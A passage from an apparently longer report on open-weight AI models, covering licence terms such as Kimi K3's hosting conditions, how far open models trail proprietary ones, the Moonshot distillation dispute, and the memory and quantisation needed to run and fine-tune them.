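A release can include every part and still restrict what people do with it. The simplest licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence, which covers Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, lets people use, change and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, also grants rights to the developer's relevant patents and requires people to mark the files they changed. In 2025 the Linux Foundation published OpenMDW, a similarly permissive licence written to cover weights, data and code together.

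Other developers write their own terms.

| Model | Licence | Terms for companies that host it | Branding | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice | None |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | Keep the notices | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Display "Kimi K3" in very large products | None, beyond obeying the law |
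| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | "Built with Muse Spark Open" on all products | Military and critical infrastructure |

Kimi K3's licence lets anyone run, modify, publish and sell the model, but Moonshot AI adds two conditions for large businesses. First, a company that lets customers fine-tune a model or send it their own requests needs an agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of Kimi K3 if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Revenue from any of their businesses counts. Second, a product that uses Kimi K3 must display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, or that reaches it through Moonshot or an approved host.

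Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. In early talks, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report relayed by Outlook Business. MongoDB responded to the same problem by demanding that cloud companies publish their source code, while Moonshot asks for an agreement and, it seems, a share of the revenue.

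Published weights were supposed to let people without the hardware for a very large model choose who hosts it for them. These terms weaken that choice, because every sizeable host now needs Moonshot's consent and Moonshot can influence the price. A company that runs the model for itself is unaffected.

Developers seem to be tightening the terms on their strongest models while loosening them elsewhere. Kimi K2's licence added only the branding rule to the MIT text (Willison, 2026), and K3's licence introduced the hosting condition. Zhipu replaced MIT with its own licence for GLM-5.3, which requires a security review for companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Meta released its small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, but wrote a restrictive licence for the much larger Muse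 Spark Open. Google, by contrast, reserved a right to restrict use remotely in its terms for the first three generations of Gemma and dropped it for Gemma 4. Developers may be tightening terms on their strongest models because hosting fees are worth collecting only on models that many customers would pay to use.

Some licences restrict how a model may be used. BLOOM's licence, one of a family called Responsible AI Licenses, bans a list of harmful applications. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that the French government's digital regulation centre prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical use, but says that researchers still need to find out how well such licences work. Meta's terms for its early Llama models banned military use, but researchers linked to the Chinese army built a military tool on one of them.

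In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called these licences nonfree and unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It also complained that they don't require what users need to control their own computing, such as the complete training inputs. Both of the Open Source Initiative's definitions rule out use restrictions too.

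Courts have enforced conditions in ordinary open-source licences. In 2008 a US appeals court held that a company could be liable for copyright infringement for copying free model-railway software without crediting its authors, because giving credit was a condition of the licence. Courts have tested few, if any, of these conditions for model weights. Lambert said in October 2026 that much of this was untested, and that branding rules had "largely" never stuck.

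A court would first have to decide whether copyright covers weights. American copyright law protects only what human authors create, and a training program sets the weights automatically. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on the question. If copyright does not apply, a licence can probably work only as a contract, which binds those who agreed to it but not necessarily someone who got the files from a third party. Copyleft would have the same weakness, since it depends on the author's right to sue for infringement.

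### The four freedoms, applied to weights

The MIT and Apache licences grant Freedom 0, the freedom to run the program for any purpose. Muse Spark Open's licence denies it to military users and operators of critical infrastructure, and Kimi K3's makes it conditional for large hosts. Hardware is another obstacle, although Meta ran Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory.

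Freedom 1 covers both studying and changing a program. With weights, changing a model is fairly easy, but studying it is much harder. Someone with a few thousand good examples can fine-tune a model without knowing anything about its original data. A researcher can inspect every number in the file, but the numbers have no names or comments, and they don't show which documents the developer used, what it filtered out or what it rewarded.

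Open weights best satisfy freedom 2, the freedom to pass on copies. All the licences described here permit it, and copying requires only storage and bandwidth.

Users mostly have freedom 3 as well, the freedom to distribute modified versions, though Kimi K3's conditions also apply to any derivative. None of these licences is copyleft, so a company may fine-tune a model and keep the result private. If it publishes the new weights, others can fine-tune them without the company's data.

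### Can anyone rebuild the model?

In the history of free software, source code was all one needed to rebuild a program (condition 3), and rebuilding was cheap (condition 4).

An open-weight release does not meet condition 3. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is machine code, since an automatic process produces both from material that people could have read, and both are hard to read. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* rejected this comparison because the arithmetic in a model is exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. But the instructions in machine code are also exactly defined, and a reader can follow each step of either without learning why it is there. Fine-tuning makes weights far easier to change than machine code, which is a better reason to distinguish them.

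Fine-tuning has limits, though. Slater and Masiello point out that everyone who builds on a pretrained model is constrained by its maker's choices, while a programmer with source code can change any part. If a developer left a language out of the pretraining data, for instance, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples will not make up for it.

A full release like Olmo 3 comes much closer to meeting the condition. Anyone with the files has the whole training recipe and can change any step. But they probably can't confirm that the recipe produced exactly the released weights, because small differences in how chips round and add numbers build up over hundreds of thousands of adjustments. Software projects, by contrast, can often compile a program twice and get identical files.

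Any model of useful size takes too much computing power for most users to rebuild after a change. A programmer who corrects a mistake in Linux can rebuild the kernel in minutes. Someone who finds a mistake in Olmo 3's pretraining data needs 1,024 H100 GPUs for about seven weeks to retrain the model without it.

Larger models cost even more to train. Suppose Meta trained Muse Spark Open on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for a recent model. With 42 billion active weights, pretraining would take 6 × 4.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is more than 5 million processor-hours, or about $10 million at $2 an hour. This excludes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and failed experiments, and an outsider would first have to find the data.

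Checkpoints reduce the cost of some changes. Someone who wants to change Olmo 3's reasoning but keep its knowledge can start from the published base model and repeat only the later stages. Those stages took nine of the 56 days, and repeating them would cost about $440,000 at the same rental price. A large research grant could cover that, but it is still far more than the cost of compiling a program.

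### Are "open" AI systems really closed?

The best-known criticism of the whole idea comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that open releases can offer some transparency, and let people reuse and extend a model. Their argument is that these benefits do not spread power:

1. Building a large model, and serving it to many people, takes compute, data, skilled labour and development software as well as weights.
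2. A few large companies dominate these resources, and publishing a model does not hand any of them over.
3. The companies gain from openness themselves. Outsiders improve their models and tools without pay, and the firms can use the word "open" to argue for lighter regulation.
4. Openness alone will therefore leave the industry concentrated, and may even strengthen the companies that practise it.

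*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) relates this to the charge of "open washing", in which firms claim the ethical credit of open source without meeting its requirements.

The evidence on chips and on records of use supports the first two steps. Free software also offers precedents. Slater and Masiello mention Android, which is open source, although Google keeps significant control over its development and the mobile market remains concentrated. The third step depends on companies' motives, which vary. Judging by its licence, Moonshot cares less about free improvements than about hosting revenue.

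The best reply is that although weights are not enough to build a frontier model, people who hold them, unlike API customers, can change a model cheaply and keep it. Kimi K3's licence has no termination clause. A hospital that has adapted a model to its own records can keep using that version for as long as its machines last, whatever happens to the model's developer.

Foster argues that even partly open releases let other firms learn, cut costs and build skills, and that intense competition for technological leadership may keep such releases coming. For many purposes, a firm doesn't need the best model. Slater and Masiello think much depends on whether smaller organisations can make models that are good enough for most uses, and cheap fine-tuning makes that more likely.

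Calling a model "closed" is too strong when anyone can copy, alter and keep it, but Widder, Whittaker and West are right that its users depend on the developer for the next model. Meta, for example, published no flagship weights for eighteen months after releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and it launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026.

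## How far open-weight models trail proprietary ones, and why

People who build on open-weight models depend on others to develop the next one, so its quality matters to them. Researchers usually measure how far these models trail proprietary ones as a lag, the time between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months.

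### How Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag went from 64 days to 93

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. The method has three steps:

1. Note an open-weight model's score and the day its weights became public.
2. Find the first day on which a proprietary model that the public could use had scored as high or higher.
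3. Count the days in between.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published better weights. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by then.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model, so the figure at release is the low point of a cycle. If successive leaders arrive equally far behind and at regular intervals, then:

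average lag = lag at release + half the time between leading releases

For example, if a new open-weight leader came out every 60 days, each 64 days behind at release, users of the latest one would be 94 days behind on average.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Proprietary model that got there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
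| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | One from about April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

The proprietary models in the first three rows are inferred from the dates. These five releases show no clear trend. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which put it about three months behind Moonshot's.

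The method slightly understates how far open models lag. Proprietary scores rise in jumps, and the method treats an open model that scores between two successive proprietary records as having matched the higher one. Ergo would have had the same lag if it had scored only one point above the model that led before Fable 5.

### Why other measures give longer lags

Using its own index, which combines many tests, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed proprietary ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

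The difference between three and four months is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by Raschka's method. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score of 150 would only have matched GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, while a score at the top of the range would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best models then on sale.

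The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind in October 2026. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, though the test has only 60 photographs. The UK AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). There was no lag in front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in July, when developers comparing answers blind preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Open-model developers probably put most of their effort into the skills that attract customers and raise public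 leaderboard rankings.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to catch the first proprietary model of each new kind in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, running most of the tests themselves. Open models took well over a year, until July 2024, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Among agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

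| Source | Skill | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Semafor, on the UK institute | Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tasks | 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months to catch two early leaders |

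Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones halves with each generation. They base this on only three generations, and newer proprietary models were already out by the time the open-weight ones caught up. For example, when K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7.

### What the scores miss

Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but Raschka's index ranked it level with a model older than Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for daily work, because Anthropic has built better software around its model and because developers can raise their scores on public tests by training on very similar tasks.

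The scores that developers publish at launch call for extra caution because the developers choose the tests and settings. Moonshot, though, conceded in its announcement that K3 had "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

All these measures also start from the day a proprietary model went on sale, which may be months after the lab finished it. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished Mythos, a model closely related to Fable 5 that it kept from the general public, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable 5 came out. If so, Anthropic may have had a model of Ergo's standard about 290 days before Amazon published Ergo. Amazon presumably also finished Ergo before publishing it,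 so the gap between the two labs is shorter, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### How labs with less compute keep up

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Training compute for individual models differs by a similar factor. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later.

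Part of the explanation is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers improve data, network designs and training recipes. In Epoch AI's October 2025 list, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 122.1 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B scored 122.9 a year later with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so the tenfold saving took nearly two years.

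A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore expect to trail by a year or two if it relied on this decline alone. This estimate is crude and comes from one pair of models, but the actual lag is only a few months, so something else is probably shortening it.

Copying may help explain why open-weight models don't trail further behind. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

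Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, doubts that copying is enough for poorer labs to keep up. Rich labs can copy poor ones just as easily, especially when the poor ones publish their methods, as DeepSeek does. A follower also needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leaders keep advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what other labs have worked out.

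Distillation helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead, because it relies on a stronger model's output. The developer sends that model a large set of problems, collects the answers and preferably the reasoning, discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. About 4 billion tokens of output can be enough to transfer much of a reasoning model's skill, whereas pretraining uses trillions. DeepSeek openly used output from its own R1 to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

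| Model | Active weights | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA, probably because it could learn how to work through problems from examples but had little room to store scientific facts. Results on one test can therefore exaggerate how much a distilled model has learned.

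Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold. Followers can distill only from models they can access, and leading labs may keep their best ones private. Followers also still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get models that reason well across many kinds of task. Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete fully at the frontier, but does not rule it out.

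### Did Moonshot build Kimi K3 on Claude?

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from sale to Chinese firms, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

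A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia's dates look wrong. Fable 5 came out on about 9 June according to Raschka's figures, and The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* also reports that K3 launched a month after Fable. Five weeks is still too short to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion weights, but it may be long enough to fine-tune one on Fable's answers.

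Anthropic had first accused Moonshot in February, alleging that it, DeepSeek and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. But Anthropic said the campaigns targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Its account therefore supports the charge that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers more strongly than it does Kratsios's claim about Fable.

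Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service may have partly tested Claude. Outsiders can avoid this problem by running the published weights on their own machines, as 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations.

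In a September advisory, three US security agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The Commerce Ministry had denied the K3 charge in July, after the US threatened sanctions, and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September it called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state-run newspaper. Anthropic's head of threat research said that the company does use distillation to improve its own models, but objects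 to rivals doing it without permission.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers noted the lack of evidence for the distillation claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. Moonshot seems likely to have trained on some of Claude's output, given how specific Anthropic's figures are, though Anthropic is an interested party. We don't know how much worse K3 would be without that output. The claim about chips is harder to assess, since Kratsios himself said only "likely". If it is true, K3 is weaker evidence that a lab can keep up with few advanced chips.

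### Why firms give away costly weights

When one product gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of the products they use with it. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia sells chips, so both can gain from good free models even if they earn nothing from the weights.

Adoption is another motive. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen, each made by somebody who has learned to work with Alibaba's models. Their theory also suggests why a firm might change its mind about openness. If customers learn little that ties them to a model, the developer does best by being fully open and charging a high fee while it can. If they learn somewhat more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If they learn a great deal, the developer can open up again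 because they are likely to stay anyway. The theory assumes that the developer charges for use, so it fits Alibaba's paid hosting better than a free download.

Companies with a profitable proprietary model have more to lose from open releases, so they tend to publish something weaker. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI scores it about nine points lower than GPT-5. Challengers have less revenue to protect and need to attract attention. After DeepSeek published R1, several other Chinese labs released open-weight models, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed ones.

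National strategy probably matters too. China's foreign ministry promotes AI development that is "open, inclusive, universally beneficial". Downloadable models also let Chinese firms reach foreign customers who would not send their data to China. Foreign hosts supply the chips to run these models, which helps firms that cannot freely buy the best chips. Since publishing models also benefits these companies commercially, it is hard to say how much government strategy influences their decision to publish.

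### What happened when Meta stopped

Meta was the leading sponsor of open weights for two years. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that openness would protect privacy, expose models to more safety scrutiny and bring in outside improvements. Llama 3.1 405B, released that month, was only 71 days behind proprietary models. Llama 4 was disappointing, with its Maverick version scoring 133.5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, against 144 for OpenAI's o3 that month. Meta then reportedly discussed abandoning the largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one. When it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, it said it would "eventually" offer open versions, and it did so six months later.

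Meta's decision to withhold the weights of Muse Spark, launched on 8 April 2026, gives a rough idea of how much one company can affect the lag. The model scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, a level that proprietary models had reached in early February. Had Meta published the weights at launch, open models would have trailed by about two months. Instead, the best open-weight release that month was Kimi K2.6, which was at least five months behind by the same method. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller.

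Chinese developers replaced Meta as the leading developers of open models, so open models did not fall far behind overall. But these firms can also pull back from open releases, as Meta did. Ho saw signs in April 2026 that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases, and Alibaba already offers some of its strongest Qwen models only through an API.

### Do open models undercut the research they follow?

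A frontier lab spends billions of dollars on research and recovers the money by charging for its models. If an open-weight model can do nearly the same work a few months later, many companies can host it, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. Cloutier and colleagues think this would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. The labs would then have less to spend on their next models, and open developers would eventually suffer too, because they would have less to copy.

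*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) compared the launch of Kimi K3 to that of DeepSeek's R1, after which share prices fell. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly choosing cheaper models like Kimi.

Anthropic's revenue has so far held up better than this argument suggests. According to Cloutier and colleagues, it added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue after May 2025, while open models were catching up fastest. However, Blodget estimates that revenue barely grew between July and September 2026, around the time K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, though three months of estimates cannot show that open models were the cause.

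A lead of even a few months can also earn enough to pay for a great deal of training. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have lately released a model every 51 days on average, which gives customers who want the best one a reason to keep paying. Many also pay for products built around the model, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

Some of the profit that labs lose to open-weight models goes to customers as lower prices. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid being locked in, though cloud firms also gain from free models. The threat to research would become serious if the lag shrank to a few weeks, or if most customers decided that a model a few months old was good enough. Neither had clearly happened by December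 2026.

### How few sponsors there are

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed proprietary models by 93 days and Ergo by 177. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, the open-weight lag that day would have been at most 84 days longer. Losing several leading developers at once would be much worse. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from a few companies, mainly Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and Amazon in the United States. Each company decides whether to publish the weights every time it develops a new model.

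Replacing them would be expensive, but perhaps less so than you would expect from the chip figures. The training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $16 million at the Olmo team's cost per FLOP. A government programme or a large foundation could pay for that. It would also have to fund the experiments leading up to the final run and the expert-written tasks for the later stages of training, and hire researchers to whom the leading labs can offer more money. Ho estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year.

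## Running and adapting open-weight models

Running a downloaded model requires a machine with enough memory to hold it. In 2026, hobbyists can run a good small model on a graphics card or laptop. The strongest open-weight models need a server with at least $200,000 worth of chips, so most people who use them probably rent one.

### How much memory a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a machine has to keep all of a model's weights in fast memory. The space they take up is:

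memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. They take up 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 550 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding Ergo would take eighteen of them even at 4 bits.

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest version, a program splits the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that scale. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.33, −0.12 and 0.06 become 7, −2 and 1, which the machine later reads as 0.35, −0.10 and 0.05. Four bits can represent sixteen such whole numbers. The scales also take up space, and developers usually leave the most sensitive weights at higher precision, so real files are larger than the formula gives. TrustList's *Ergo* lists the 4-bit version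 at 626 gigabytes.

Storing a model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 saves roughly 70% of the memory. According to the documentation for SGLang, a free program for running models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, needs eight of Nvidia's B200 processors at 16 bits but can run on four at 4 bits.

The rounding usually does little harm, though the damage can be uneven. FriendliAI, a hosting company, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a model called Inkling-Small. The score on graduate-level science questions fell from 89.2% to 88.0%. On a test of calling other software, the share of correct calls barely changed, but the average of the category scores dropped by 5.6 points, probably because most of the errors were in categories with few questions.

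Mixture-of-experts designs save something different. Ergo has 256 experts, or groups of weights, and uses eight for each token, plus one that always runs, so only 55 billion weights are active at a time. The next token may need different experts, so all of them still have to be in memory, but the machine reads far fewer weights for each token it writes. Reading is usually what limits speed for a single user:

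maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the active weights

At 4 bits per weight, Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes, but because it is divided into experts, it uses only 27.5 gigabytes of weights for each token. Apple's top laptop has 128 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Ergo, and reads 614 gigabytes per second. With enough memory, it could generate up to 22 tokens per second, faster than most people read. If Ergo had no experts, the laptop would have to read all 550 gigabytes for each token and would generate about one per second.

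### What runs on a card, a laptop and a server

| Machine | Memory | An open-weight model that fits | Size at about 4 bits or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Qwen 3.8, 27 billion weights | 17 GB |
| Top MacBook Pro | 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion weights | 81 GB |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300s | About 2.3 TB | Qwen 3.8, 2.4 trillion weights | About 1.2 TB |

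The card and laptop figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The server configuration comes from HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*. Memory must hold the text a model is processing as well as its weights. The laptop's text generation speed falls by 30% to 50% once that text passes about 10,000 tokens, which a programming task can easily reach.

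In September 2026 Mozilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare the best open-weight model for each size of machine with the best model of any kind. The best open-weight model for one server scored 10 points lower, and the best for one graphics processor scored 23 points lower. The highest score for a model that fitted on the top MacBook Pro rose from 14 in March 2025 to 47 in May 2026. At that rate, 23 points is about ten months of progress, although Mozilla used a slightly later version of the index than the one used for the MacBook scores.

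This roughly agrees with an older estimate. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that an RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of its findings kept by Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be longer.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* overstates the laptop's progress when it describes it as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, because a score of 20 on the index does not mean twice the intelligence of 10. The scores are also for the uncompressed models, and the author estimates that 4-bit copies score one to three points lower. But the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout, so nearly all of the improvement came from better models, whereas an Altair owner had to buy new hardware to get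 a comparable gain.

Small models fall furthest behind on long tasks. Amazon (2026) published these scores with Ergo, most of them from its own runs:

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 (proprietary) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 84.4 | 89.0 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 75.2 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 67.3 |
| Work in a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.2 | 63.3 | 46.2 | 12.9 |
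| Very long tasks (Amazon's private test) | 72.6 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 6.0 |

Inkling 2 Small, the smaller open-weight model in the comparison, beats Fable on professional work and is not far behind in programming, but it fails almost all of the longest tasks. The larger open-weight models also fail almost all of these tasks, which suggests that size is only part of the explanation. However, Amazon designed the test of the longest tasks itself.

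In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running Qwen models at a small software company on a professional graphics card, which paid for itself within two or three months. Ellis still doesn't trust the model to work unsupervised, because it sometimes gets stuck in loops or makes things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

So condition 1, an affordable complete machine, is met for models roughly a year behind the frontier. It is not met for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only about three months behind by Raschka's measure but takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight.

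### Copying the connections and adding parts

Condition 2, that rivals could copy parts and interfaces, holds well for the software around a model. Many programs send their requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and free server programs accept the same format. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page gives a single command that starts such a server. A firm can often switch from OpenAI's service to its own machine by changing an address and a model name, although it still has to check that the new model does the job. The companies that cloned the IBM PC had to do far more work to imitate its BIOS.

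Ordinary fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights and takes about 16 bytes of memory for each one, because the program has to store gradients and running totals as well as the weights themselves. For a model with 27 billion weights, that is about 430 gigabytes. Another method takes much less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. Suppose one table in the network has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. The program trains two thin tables, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, then multiplies them together and adds the result to the original. The thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. The frozen weights can stay at 4 bits each, so someone who can run a model on one card can often adapt it on the same card. Adapters are also small enough to share easily.

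The parallel with GNU does not extend to the model itself. GNU volunteers could rewrite Unix one utility at a time, but nobody can write a better replacement for one of Ergo's experts from a specification, because training did not give the experts separate, documented functions. Hardware can also tie users to a supplier. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, which may make it harder to run on other hardware at first.

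r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, is probably the closest thing to the Homebrew Computer Club. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions from March 2023 to January 2025. Members valued privacy, the freedom to experiment, and models that no company could change or withdraw. The main deterrents were the better performance of proprietary models and a steep learning curve, since the tools come from many separate projects. Members spent much of their effort making new models work with existing tools.

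### What people download

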